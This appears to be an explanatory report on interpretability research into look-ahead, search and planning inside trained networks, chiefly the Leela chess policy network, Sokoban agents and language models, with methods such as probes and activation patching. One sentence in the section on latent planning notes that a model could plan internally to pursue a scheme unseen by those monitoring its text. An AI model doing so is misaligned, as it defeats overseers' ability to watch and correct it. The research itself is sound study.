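# Evidence of look-ahead, search and planning inside trained neural networks

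## What planning, look-ahead and search mean, and how researchers look for them inside a network

In artificial intelligence research, planning means choosing an action by working out what would follow from it. Programmers have built chess engines on this principle for decades. An engine generates its possible moves, the replies to each, and the answers to those replies, then plays the move that leads to the best outcome it can find. A neural network instead gets its procedure from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the output is good. Nobody writes down the steps by which the network picks a chess move or the next word of a poem, so researchers have to work out what procedure those numbers amount to. One question they have studied is whether it ever includes looking ahead.

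Good results do not show whether a network looks ahead. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero contains a neural network called the policy network, which turns a position directly into a probability for every legal move. Engineers normally run this network inside a search program, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess without that program. It might do this by following lines of play several moves deep, or by applying a vast stock of rules about what good moves look like. The second explanation is plausible because earlier research suggests that networks of this design tend to add up the results of many short computations.

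The same question arises with writing. Suppose a language model, a network that produces text a word or part of a word at a time, is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and has to add a second line that rhymes. It could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that ends with it. Or it could start writing and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) calls improvisation. A reader cannot tell from the finished couplet which happened.

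Better behavioural tests give stronger evidence of planning but don't settle the question. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can never pull one back, so a careless push may make the level unsolvable. Some trained networks solve more Sokoban levels if they get time to compute before their first move, as one would expect of a planner. But *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) points out that complicated learned rules might produce the same pattern. These and other researchers therefore study what happens inside the network, which requires definitions of planning that a network can fail to meet and tools for reading and altering what it computes.

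### Four ways to choose a move

A *heuristic* is a rule that maps features of the present situation to an action without representing any future step. "Put rooks on open files" is an example in chess. A network could play very well by combining thousands of heuristics, each sensitive to fine detail.

*Look-ahead* means using a representation of at least one future step to choose the present one. Considering a single line of play is enough. If a network's internal numbers encode the move it will make two turns from now, but it would choose the same present move without that information, it is not looking ahead in this sense.

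*Search* is look-ahead that compares two or more possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela's policy network uses look-ahead along one line of play, but they note as a limitation that they did not test whether it compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, argues that the same network does compare several lines, a further claim that needs its own evidence.

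*Planning* asks for the most. Bush and colleagues treat a plan as a sequence of potential future actions and set three conditions for an agent, meaning a program that acts in some environment, to count as planning:

- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it does.

Bush and colleagues chose this wording because the usual definition in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, would have decided the question in advance. Researchers in that field normally say that an agent plans when it consults a world model, a component that predicts how each action changes the environment. A *model-free* agent is built without one, so by that definition it could never plan, whatever happened inside it. Bush and colleagues still require the agent to predict the consequences of its actions, but they don't specify how. Their definition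 is close to older ones in other fields. Classical AI treats planning as finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal, and the neuroscientists Mattar and Lengyel define it as selecting actions "in terms of the desirability of their outcomes".

The step from search to planning is smaller than the step from look-ahead to search. To plan, an agent must also judge candidates by what they would bring about. A procedure that ranked three continuations by how often similar ones appeared in training would be searching but not planning. An agent can plan while considering candidates one at a time. If it drafts a route for a box, finds a wall in the way and drafts another, it has evaluated a plan and rejected it. Bush and colleagues count such behaviour as evidence of planning.

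Planning agents differ in how much of the planning their designers build in. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go, is given the rules of the game and a hand-written search algorithm. MuZero, its successor, learns its own model of the environment but keeps the hand-written search. Another agent, Thinker, also learns how to search, within a framework its designers built. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues study has neither an explicit model nor an explicit search algorithm. It is the only entry in its cell of their table of planning systems, where it is labelled a "potential example".

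### Three hard cases

A chess player can choose the same move by heuristic, look-ahead or search. Suppose the move is a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once and the opponent can usually save only one. The player uses a heuristic if she sees that her knight can reach a square that attacks both king and rook, and plays the move because she has learned that this pattern is good. The pattern is good because of the capture that follows, but she need not think about the capture to use the rule. She looks ahead if she pictures the king moving away and the knight taking the rook, and plays the fork for that reason. She searches if she also compares that line with the one that follows a quiet bishop move.

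Some chess endings with few pieces have lookup tables that list a perfect move for every position. A program that reads its moves from one plays without error but does not look ahead, because finding the right entry involves no representation of any later position. Building the table took a lot of computation about the future, but that happened before the game began. Reinforcement learning researchers call the corresponding process in training *background planning*, in which an agent uses a world model while it learns in order to end up with better habits. Bush and colleagues exclude this and use "planning" only for what happens at the moment of decision, as this report does from here on.

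Suppose each entry in the table gives the best move and, in a second column, the four moves likely to follow. The table now contains correct information about the future, but the program would play exactly the same game if someone erased the second column. Much of the early evidence about networks is equally consistent with this table and with a player who looks ahead.

The last case is an engine with an explicit search tree, such as the complete Leela system. It clearly plans, since it builds a tree of positions, concentrates on the promising branches and picks its move from the results. But people wrote the program that does this planning, and the network inside might contribute nothing beyond heuristics. Jenner and colleagues therefore studied the policy network by itself. Its developers had trained that version on the output of searches by an earlier model. The network may have learned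 the results as a stock of good moves, much like the lookup table, or it may have learned to do a little search because that was the easiest way to reproduce them. We can't tell which from the training procedure alone.

Language models can plan by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Planning that happens only in a model's internal computation is called *latent planning*. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this matters partly because a model could use it to pursue a scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

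### What a network computes

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input, such as a chess position or a sentence, enters as lists of numbers. Each *layer* multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called *weights*, adds up the products, adjusts the sums by a simple fixed rule and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers computed along the way, called *activations*, depend on the input. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*. Leela's policy network has 15 layers and about 109 million weights and produces its move probabilities in one forward pass.

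Leela's network and today's large language models are both transformers, which keep a separate list of activations for each position in the input. In a language model, a position holds a token, which is a word or part of a word. In Leela, a position is one of the board's 64 squares, so a researcher can ask what the network computes "at h4" and expect an answer that makes sense to a chess player. The two main kinds of layer are multi-layer perceptrons, which process information within a position, and *attention* layers, which move it between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Each attention layer has several heads. For every pair of positions, each head computes a number that sets how much information passes from one to the other, so each head in Leela computes 64 × 64, or 4,096, numbers.

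### Reading activations with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. In the Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues, each layer has 32 activations for each square of the grid. The researchers let the agent play 3,000 levels and recorded, for every square at every moment, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. The probe has a list of 32 weights for each of the five possible answers (never, up, down, left or right). It multiplies the activations by each list, adds up the products, and predicts the answer with the highest total. If its predictions are accurate on levels it was not trained on, then those 32 activations contain information about a future push.

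The probe is small, with 160 weights in all. A large classifier might work out the future push by itself from information about the level's layout in the activations, so its success wouldn't show that the network had worked out the push. To check for this, Bush and colleagues also train the same probe on the raw picture of the level instead of the agent's activations. Jenner and colleagues train theirs on a copy of Leela with random weights, where it reaches 15% accuracy, compared with 92% on the trained network.

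Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its future outputs very well, although the task requires no planning. In practice, earlier research has found probes decoding information that the network does not use. Cruz reports that Leela's activations encode the opponent's replies, but his other experiments found no conclusive sign that those replies affect the choice of move.

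### Changing activations to see what depends on them

To show that a network uses a piece of information, an experimenter has to intervene in its computation. *Activation patching* replaces one activation, or a small group, with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a language model that continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, the experimenter runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, replaces the activations at one layer with the saved ones, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced activations carried information about the landmark and the answer depended on it. Repeating this for each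 layer and position maps where that information matters.

The second sentence determines what the map shows. Replacing the Louvre sentence with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the landmark the same, so the experiment locates the activations that carry the language. The direction of patching also matters. Patching activations from an altered input into a normal run tests whether the original activations were *necessary* for the right answer. Patching activations from the normal run into an altered one tests whether they were *sufficient* to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For chess, the two inputs are boards with a small difference, such as an added or missing piece, that changes the best move.

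Researchers studying chess networks mostly report an intervention's effect as the change in a move's *log odds*. If the network assigns probability p to a move, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A move at 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. Lowering its log odds by 1.5 reduces the odds to about 0.22 and the probability to 0.22/1.22, or about 18%.

A reduction of 1.5 in log odds divides a move's odds by roughly 4.5, whatever its initial probability. The change in probability does depend on that starting point. A move at 99% falls to about 96%, and one at 10% falls to about 2%. An average reduction in log odds therefore measures how strongly an intervention pushed against the right move, but not how often the network went on to prefer a different one.

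*Ablation* is less precise. The experimenter removes a component, usually by setting it to zero, and observes how the network's output changes. The activations in the Colosseum sentence carry several pieces of information, for instance that the text is English, that it concerns a certain building and that a place name is due. Zeroing the activations destroys all of this, so if the answer fails, the experimenter learns only that something in them mattered. Some researchers instead replace the component with its average value over many inputs, reasoning that zero has no special meaning for the network. Ablation is simple because it needs no second input, and comparing the effects of removing different components can make it informative. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) wiped from a Sokoban agent's memory the activations they had identified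 as its planned route. The agent then solved far fewer levels, while wiping the other activations did much less damage.

*Steering* adds something. The experimenter picks a direction, meaning a list of numbers as long as the list of activations, and adds it on in order to push the network towards a certain representation. A trained probe supplies such directions for free. The 32 weights with which the Sokoban probe recognises "a box will leave this square to the right" are also 32 numbers that one can add to the activations at that square:

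g′ = g + w

Here g stands for the activations at the square, w for the probe's weights for "right", and g′ for the altered activations the agent continues with. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and used additions like this to steer the agent onto the long route, which it would not otherwise choose. This usually worked. Adding random directions of similar size worked much less often, and the argument depends on this comparison because a large enough change in any direction will disturb a network somehow. Researchers can also subtract a direction. Nainani and colleagues subtract the direction for a word that a language model has not yet written and check whether the text before that word changes.

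### Features and graphs

Patching and ablation say where something important happens. They leave open what it is, because a single activation in a large language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. One remedy is a *transcoder*, a second network that researchers train to imitate one of the first network's multi-layer perceptrons. It receives the same input h and must produce the same output, but it has to pass through a much longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero for any given input:

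z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and the imitated output is W_dec z + b_dec

The W and b terms are the transcoder's own weights, and f is a simple fixed function. Each entry of z is a *transcoder feature*. Because so few features are active at once, each often matches one recognisable concept or word. Researchers label a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. Nainani and colleagues use a similar tool, the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's activations from a similarly sparse list.

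Researchers can use features instead of raw activations to draw a network's computation as a graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) replaces a language model's perceptrons with transcoders and traces, for one prompt at a time, which features strengthen others and which promote the final word. The graph's nodes are input words, features and possible outputs, and each link has a number for how much its source directly increases its target. The method became known through an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025). Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Dallas, then features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer became "Sacramento".

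A graph describes the stand-in and suggests a hypothesis about the original model, which the swap tests by changing features while the original runs. Hanna and Ameisen note that the graph's links are exact only if one holds fixed how the attention heads distribute information, so a basic graph does not explain why a head attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues have since extended the method to cover that. The approach also takes a lot of work, because researchers must train transcoders for every model they study. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) avoided transcoders and used only probes and patching, which made it possible to examine language models with up to 70 billion weights.

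### From tools to definitions

To show look-ahead, researchers need evidence that a network's activations represent a future step and that its present choice depends on that representation. Nainani and colleagues apply this standard to language models. They accept a feature as evidence of planning only if it encodes a word the model has yet to write, and if suppressing it early changes the words in between and removes the later word from the text. Their test does not check whether the model considered any other word, so under the stricter definitions above, it detects look-ahead rather than planning.

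Bush and colleagues use probes to test whether the agent forms plans, and steering to test whether those plans influence its actions. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans is less direct. They decode the plan at successive moments of the agent's computation and show cases in which the agent replaces a route that would fail with one that works, and they describe this evidence as qualitative. A sharper experiment has to compare two continuations, make one of them worse, and check whether the network switches to the other. Cruz tries this on Leela by altering the squares that matter to one of two good lines.

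## Look-ahead: future moves inside a chess network

Earlier studies of learned reasoning mostly looked at simple tasks and at networks trained for the purpose, such as a small transformer that finds paths through trees. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of the chess engine Leela, which its developers had trained to win games. They examined the network without the engine's search program, and in June 2024 they reported that in some positions it represents its own future moves and uses those representations to choose its current move.

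In one of their puzzles, White's knight can jump to g6 and check the black king on h8. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Without the rook move, the knight jump would give a piece away. These three moves are the puzzle's *principal variation*, the line in which both sides play their best moves. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

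Given the starting board, the network returns probabilities only for White's first move, not for the whole line. After Black's capture, it evaluates the new board in a separate forward pass, with nothing carried over from the first, and chooses the rook move. Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether the first pass already represents the rook move, and whether the choice of the knight move depends on that representation.

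### How the network turns a board into a move

For each of the 64 squares, the input specifies which piece stands there and whether it belongs to the player or the opponent. It also lists the squares that some type of piece could reach from there in one move, so the network does not have to learn from scratch how pieces move. The network computes 768 activations per square from this input, and its 15 layers update them. Each layer has 24 attention heads, or 360 in all. The perceptrons are small for a transformer of this size, so the network relies unusually heavily on attention.

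The last step scores each possible move using only the activations on its *source* square, where the piece starts, and its *target* square, where it lands. The information that favors the knight jump must therefore have reached g6 or the knight's starting square by the end. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store future moves in the same way, with information about the rook move on d4 or h4, so they looked for it there. The network also has a second output, the *value head*, which uses the same 15 layers to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

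*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela trains by playing against itself, running a search before each move. The search tries promising moves more often than poor ones, and the policy network learns to reproduce the share of visits each move received. The value head learns to predict the result of the game. Training thus rewards the policy network for immediately predicting what a search would find.

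Jenner and colleagues made one change to the network, training it further until it behaved the same when given only the current board. The original takes in the last eight boards of a game, and its output sometimes depended on this history for unclear reasons. They removed this dependence because altering one board is much easier than inventing a plausible altered history. The modified network was as strong as the original, and some heads they had already interpreted seemed to work as before.

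### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which Leela would probably look ahead, though they do not claim that it always does. They began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website. Each puzzle has one winning first move and a principal variation at least three moves long.

Many of these puzzles have solutions that a player could find by rule of thumb. To remove them, the researchers used Little Demon 2, a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 weights. They dropped every puzzle in which this network gave more than 10% probability to any of the moves the player has to find. In the remaining positions, the large network does something that the small one can't. Erik Jenner, the paper's lead author, recalls in the post he and his colleagues wrote to announce it that early results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy and that filtering immediately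 made them cleaner.

Jenner and colleagues also dropped every puzzle in which Leela itself gave any of the player's moves a probability below 50%, because they know which future move to look for only when Leela solves the puzzle. If it fails, it may be following any of many wrong lines. (Sandmann and colleagues later found a way to study some of these failures, those in which the right move appears in the middle layers and is lost before the output.) Finally, Jenner and colleagues required the weak network to give Black's reply a probability of at least 50%. If Black had two good replies, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, so there would be no single third move to look for.

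About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, passed the filters. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on the experimental results. The filters use only the networks' outputs, so they do not select for any particular internal mechanism, but they do change the mix of puzzles. The first and second moves land on the same square in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, because the player often sacrifices a piece that the opponent captures, as with the knight on g6.

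### Finding a board that differs in the right way

Activation patching also needs a second board for each puzzle. When Jenner and colleagues patched from another puzzle chosen at random, many parts of the network seemed important, so they learned little. They needed a nearly identical board where the winning move no longer worked, for a reason that a simple rule would miss.

They generated candidates automatically by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square, which typically yields a few hundred boards per position. They kept those on which Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%. Then they discarded boards on which the weak network's log odds for that move also fell by more than 0.2, since these changes tended to spoil the move in an obvious way, for instance by placing an enemy pawn where it attacks the target square. They also discarded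 boards that greatly improved the player's position, where the original move became less likely only because a better one had appeared. From the rest, they chose the board that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

In the example, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the king on h8, so a piece there would block the rook's check. The knight can still jump to g6 and the pawn can still capture it, so the change matters only once the rook reaches h4.

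### The square where the rook will land

Jenner and colleagues took the network's activations on the altered board in each pair, patched them into its run on the original board for one square in one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell.

In the example, patching has the largest effect at h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The h6 and g6 results follow from the network's design. Only the input at h6 differs between the boards, so any later difference has to come from there, and the network computes the score of the knight move partly from g6. But nothing in the design requires the network to use h4, which is empty on the board it receives and which no piece will reach until the third move.

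The same pattern holds across the puzzles. Patching the target square of the third move in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averages 0.55 in layer 10, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to about 37%. The effect of patching the third move's target is more than three times as large, even though taking the largest effect in each puzzle favours the other squares.

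Individual puzzles varied considerably around these averages. Jenner told the podcast host Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that effects were usually large where they appeared, but that some puzzles showed none even after the filtering. He and his co-authors inspected some of these puzzles by hand and could explain many of them, for example because a heuristic might already find the move. He added that readers perhaps should not be convinced by such after-the-fact explanations.

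Two results surprised the researchers, who could not fully explain either. First, the squares of the second move, Black's reply, do not have a similar effect. Perhaps the reply is too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or perhaps damaging the network's information about Black's best reply does not lower its evaluation of White's first move. Second, the network seems to store information mainly on target squares and little on source squares. Cruz later confirmed this by patching the source squares separately, which had a negligible effect.

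### An attention head that links the third move to the first

If the network uses information stored on h4 to choose a move to g6, some component has to carry that information between the squares. Attention heads are the obvious candidates. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn, and L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

L12H12 uses 4,096 numbers to set the flow of information between squares. The number for the flow from the third move's target to the first move's target was often large, and in 29.8% of puzzles it was the largest. The paper describes the head as moving information "backward in time", meaning only that information about a later move travels to the square of an earlier one.

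They then set only this number to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million such numbers for each board, so general damage is unlikely to explain why this one matters so much. The order of the layers also fits look-ahead, since patching the third move's target matters most around layers 10 and 11, while patching the first move's target matters more after layer 12.

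In the remaining puzzles, up to nine in ten, cutting this link has an effect of less than 1.5, so L12H12 is probably one of several routes. We also don't know how the head picks out h4. Leela's attention scores combine the usual comparison of two squares with a second term, which a small extra network computes from the whole board. Jenner and colleagues did not study where the combined scores come from.

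The link also depends on the kind of puzzle. When the first and second moves land on different squares, the comparison reverses, and removing the other 4,095 numbers does more damage than removing the one. Cruz divided the three-move puzzles into finer groups and found that L12H12 mattered most when the first two moves share a target square and the third goes elsewhere. Patching the head in those puzzles had an average effect of 0.73, and it mattered especially when the line ended in mate. When all three moves went to different squares, no head stood out. The knight sacrifice on g6 therefore belongs to the type of puzzle where the evidence for L12H12 is strongest.

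Jenner and colleagues also measured how the interventions changed the log odds of a win, as estimated by the network's value head. The results were similar. Ablating L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.49, about the same size as its effect on the choice of move, and another attention head, L14H3, also proved important. This is not independent evidence, because the value head and the policy output share nearly all their computation. It does suggest that information about the third move affects the network's assessment of the position as well as its choice of move.

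### Heads that follow the moves of the pieces

Jenner and colleagues also looked for signs that the network works out what the rook move achieves. They studied a different group of heads, whose attention follows the way a particular piece moves. In a "knight head", for example, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's jump away. They identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting attention patterns on random boards. These heads are spread fairly evenly over the layers. They found weaker signs of heads for other pieces and left them out. Few puzzles in the set begin with a king move, pawns capture differently from how they advance, and the network seems to handle queens mostly by combining rook and bishop heads.

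They hypothesized that the network uses these *piece-movement heads* partly to work out the consequences of future moves. If a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack. To test this, they blocked all information flowing out of the third move's target square in the heads for the piece that makes that move, except along the connection between that square and the piece's source square. They left that connection open so that the network could still register the move. In the example, this would cut h4 off in all the rook heads except for its link with d4, and the network should then miss that a rook on h4 gives checkmate.

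The example only illustrates the method, because the experiment used puzzles whose principal variation continues past the third move, so that that move had further consequences for the network to compute. In 60% of these puzzles, blocking the heads lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Neither blocking the heads for other piece types nor blocking the flow out of a random square had much effect.

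The effect appears in far more puzzles than that of L12H12, but it is less specific. The experiment blocks many connections in up to 29 heads throughout the network, and these heads probably also do simpler things, such as tracking which pieces attack which squares on the current board. The control with other piece types is the most informative part. It shows that the damage depends on which piece will move to the third move's target square, as one would expect if the network were working out what that piece will do. If the square were merely busy, cutting it off in the bishop heads should also do damage when the moving piece is a rook.

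### Reading the third move from the activations

The interventions show that the third move's target square matters, but they do not show what the network stores there. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to name the move. Its design copies the way L12H12 compares two squares. It takes the target square of the first move, t₁, which Leela's output provides, and scores each of the 64 squares as a possible target of the third move, t₃:

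Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y ( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c )

Here h_y is the list of 768 activations on square y after a given layer, and h_t₁ is the list on the first move's target square. The learned matrix V condenses h_t₁ to 32 numbers, and the learned matrix U does the same for the candidate square's activations, h_y. The probe multiplies the two shorter lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score. It then adds a learned constant c, and softmax turns the 64 scores, one per square, into probabilities. The probe is called *bilinear* because the score is linear in each square's activations taken separately. In the example, the probe receives g6 and the right answer is h4. A second probe of the same form, with its own weights, uses the predicted target square to identify the source square, here d4.

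The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rises through the layers and peaks at 92% after layer 12. On the copy of Leela with random weights, the probe reaches 15%, still well above the one in 64 expected from blind guessing, presumably because even random weights pass on some information about the board. This control matters more here than for the Sokoban probe, because U and V together contain about 49,000 weights and the Sokoban probe has only 160. Sandmann and colleagues later reran the tests on the same network. The same filters gave them 23,601 puzzles, and their probe reached up to 90%.

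Jenner told Filan that with the probe alone he would call the result "very suggestive" but would worry about any claim about mechanisms. The interventions show that the network uses the information, but it takes some interpretation to say that the information is about a future move. The two kinds of evidence support each other, because the probe finds the third move on the square where patching does the most damage, and the idea for the probe's design came from the head that connects that square to the first move.

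The researchers did not manage to combine the two in one experiment. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harmed performance, but so did random changes of similar size. A stronger test would add a direction that makes the network predict a different third move, then check whether its first move changes to match. Bush and colleagues achieved something like this with their Sokoban agent, but Jenner said he had no such result for Leela.

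### How much of Leela's play the results cover

All these numbers come from 2.5% of a set that contained only puzzles. In the discussion under the announcement, Jenner says the mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions, though he calls this anecdotal. He also notes that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. He told Filan he guesses that some look-ahead always happens, because it is probably hard for a network to switch a mechanism off completely. He also guesses that it often has little influence because heuristics have already determined the move, but none of the experiments tests either guess.

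The effects are also generally weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the first and second moves land on different squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices might lead the network to look ahead more, or that the components they found might be specialised for sacrifices. In the second case, the network could look ahead just as much in other positions through mechanisms that nobody has identified. Apart from L12H12, the results follow the same pattern in both groups, which suggests that the finding doesn't depend only on sacrifices.

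### Look-ahead or a learned pattern

The most serious objection came from a reader of the announcement. A network trained on many attacks of this kind could learn that the knight jump to g6 tends to work when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more examples, it would learn that the attack fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check. Such a network would still need information about whether h4 was available to the rook, so damaging its activations for that square would harm its choice of move. The reader concluded that the experiments could not, even in principle, separate this kind of multi-move pattern recognition from look-ahead, since both require information about h4 and differ in how the network gets it.

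A pattern-matching network and one that looks ahead would play differently in positions unlike any in training. If no training game had contained the bishop's retreat to h6, the pattern-matching network would play the knight jump and lose a piece. The other network would look ahead to the position with the rook on h4, find that the bishop can block, and reject the line.

Jenner replied that the two are ends of a continuous range. A network might learn the bishop's defence only for these exact squares, for rook mates anywhere along the h-file, for all rook mates, or for bishop mates too. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because it uses the same attention heads in a broad range of positions. The reader answered that a broad pattern is still a pattern. He noted that human players can spot this mate at a glance, which feels quite different from calculating a line they have never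 seen.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. In this report, look-ahead requires only that the network represent a future step and use it, however it learned to do so. A rule that checked whether h4 was empty would not meet this definition. But the probe applies one fixed set of weights to thousands of puzzles it was not trained on and identifies the right square out of 64 in 92% of them. So the network represents its next move in much the same way across many different tactics, which would be unnecessary if it relied on a collection of unrelated patterns. Look-ahead in this modest sense is therefore the better reading of the evidence, though the evidence does not show that the network could follow an unfamiliar line to its end.

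To test this, the reader suggested training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but leaving one type of mate out of the examples for the second task. A network that follows its own moves to the final position should still predict the missing mates, while one that relies on patterns should not. Jenner expected the network to predict them if the missing type was narrow, but was unsure about a broad type, such as all back-rank mates. He added that the result would depend on how much computation the two tasks shared. Cruz extended the analysis to longer lines and likewise concluded that he could not say whether the behaviour was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

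Nobody has yet described the algorithm the network uses. Jenner told Filan that the experiments do not distinguish between two possibilities. The network might start from the rook's mate on h4 and work back to the knight move that makes it possible. Or it might consider several first moves, find a good follow-up for each, and judge the first moves by where they lead. Either method would leave the rook move readable on h4, and either would work less well if someone damaged that information. Only the second method compares alternatives. Each puzzle had one clearly best line, so the researchers had no second line to look for.

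## Search: comparing several continuations before choosing

If Leela's network compares rival lines, damaging its information about one of them should make it more likely to choose the other. Cruz tested this on positions with two good lines. His results are suggestive, but the procedure that produces them is hard to identify. Small transformers that find paths through graphs are easier to analyse, and in a few of them researchers have worked out nearly the whole procedure.

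### Following one line further

Cruz first sorted the chess puzzles by where the moves land, because Leela's network behaves so differently from one kind to another. He numbered the target squares in the order the moves reach them and wrote down one digit per move. The knight sacrifice on g6 is a 112 puzzle because the knight lands on square 1, Black captures it there, and the rook goes to square 2. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. In a 11223 puzzle, the player moves to a square and the opponent captures there, the same happens on a second square, and the player's last move lands on a third.

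Patching the fifth move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct first move in most types of five-move puzzle. The effect is strong for 11223, moderate for 11234 and barely visible for 11233. In three-move puzzles, the effect is likewise largest for 112, smaller for 123 and smallest for 122. Cruz suggests that the pattern of the last three moves determines the size of the effect, wherever in the line they occur. For example, 11223 ends in 223, which is the 112 pattern two moves later. If he is right, the network reuses similar machinery at different distances and did not have to learn third and fifth moves separately.

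The signal is faint by the seventh move. A probe finds that move's target square only slightly more often in Leela than in a copy with random weights, and patching the square has a small effect in most puzzle types. Cruz concludes that seven moves is about the limit of Leela's look-ahead. He had only about 2,200 puzzles of this length, even after loosening the filters to allow puzzles where the weak network gave the right first move up to 20% probability. Some of these puzzles may therefore be easier to solve by rule of thumb.

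L12H12, the attention head that links the third move to the first, also works on longer lines. In 11223 and 11234 puzzles, it carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's. A second head, L12H17, hardly matters in three-move puzzles but matters in several types of five-move puzzle, where it links the third move's square to the first's. Unlike L12H12, it matters more when the line doesn't end in mate. Leela therefore seems to have several specialised routes for information about later moves. Cruz's account of when each route operates has exceptions, such as 12344 puzzles, where L12H12 seems to do something else entirely.

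All of this concerns a single line of play, so it extends the evidence for look-ahead without bearing on search.

### Two good first moves

For the second experiment, Cruz filtered the 4,062,423 puzzles in the Lichess database. He kept those in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and, after each of them, at least 70% to one reply and one follow-up. One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's solution. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares, so that patching could separate their effects. He excluded mates because Leela seems to treat them differently. These and a few other conditions left 609 puzzles.

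In each position, Leela favours one line, A, over a rival line, B. Cruz altered each board to make the first moves of both lines much less attractive, because weakening only one line would have biased the test. He then patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square at a time.

Patching the square where B's first move lands consistently raised the log odds of A's first move, as expected, because the network computes the score of B's first move from that square. More tellingly, patching the square where B's *third* move lands often raised the log odds of A's first move too, although that square plays no part in line A. Damaging A's third move often raised the log odds of B's first move in the same way. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line and varied between puzzle types. Cruz plots four types, with 36 to 111 puzzles each, and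 finds the clearest effects in the types where L12H12 is most active.

How much this says about search depends on how Leela produces its output. The last step turns a score for each move into probabilities that add up to 1. If nearly all the probability lies on the first moves of A and B, with scores s_A and s_B, then

log odds of A ≈ s_A − s_B

Anything that lowers B's score must therefore raise A's odds, even if no part of the network compares the lines before this last subtraction. The experiment does show that a single forward pass contains information about both third moves, and that the information about each supports the first move of its own line. This is enough for search as defined here, because the network looks ahead along two lines and chooses the move with the better score. But it is the simplest kind of search, and the results give no evidence that Leela follows a line, finds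 a flaw and turns to another.

The behaviour of L12H12 fits this modest reading. In the 609 puzzles, the head moves information from the third move to the first within each line, and hardly at all between lines. Cruz did find information moving between lines in positions where two different first moves force mate. He found no such positions in the database and had to construct them by hand, and in one of them Leela chose neither mate. He interprets the movement between lines as a sign of "a sophisticated evaluation of multiple winning lines". However, a head that responds to any mating square would also produce it, and a few constructed positions cannot distinguish the two explanations.

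Learned patterns could also explain the main result. Damaging the information about one square could weaken one memorised kind of attack so that the network prefers another. Cruz does not claim to have ruled this out, and he suggests trying chess with slightly changed rules. He also says that the network often switches to the other line, but his plots show average changes in log odds. Counting how often the preferred move changed would make the case easier to judge.

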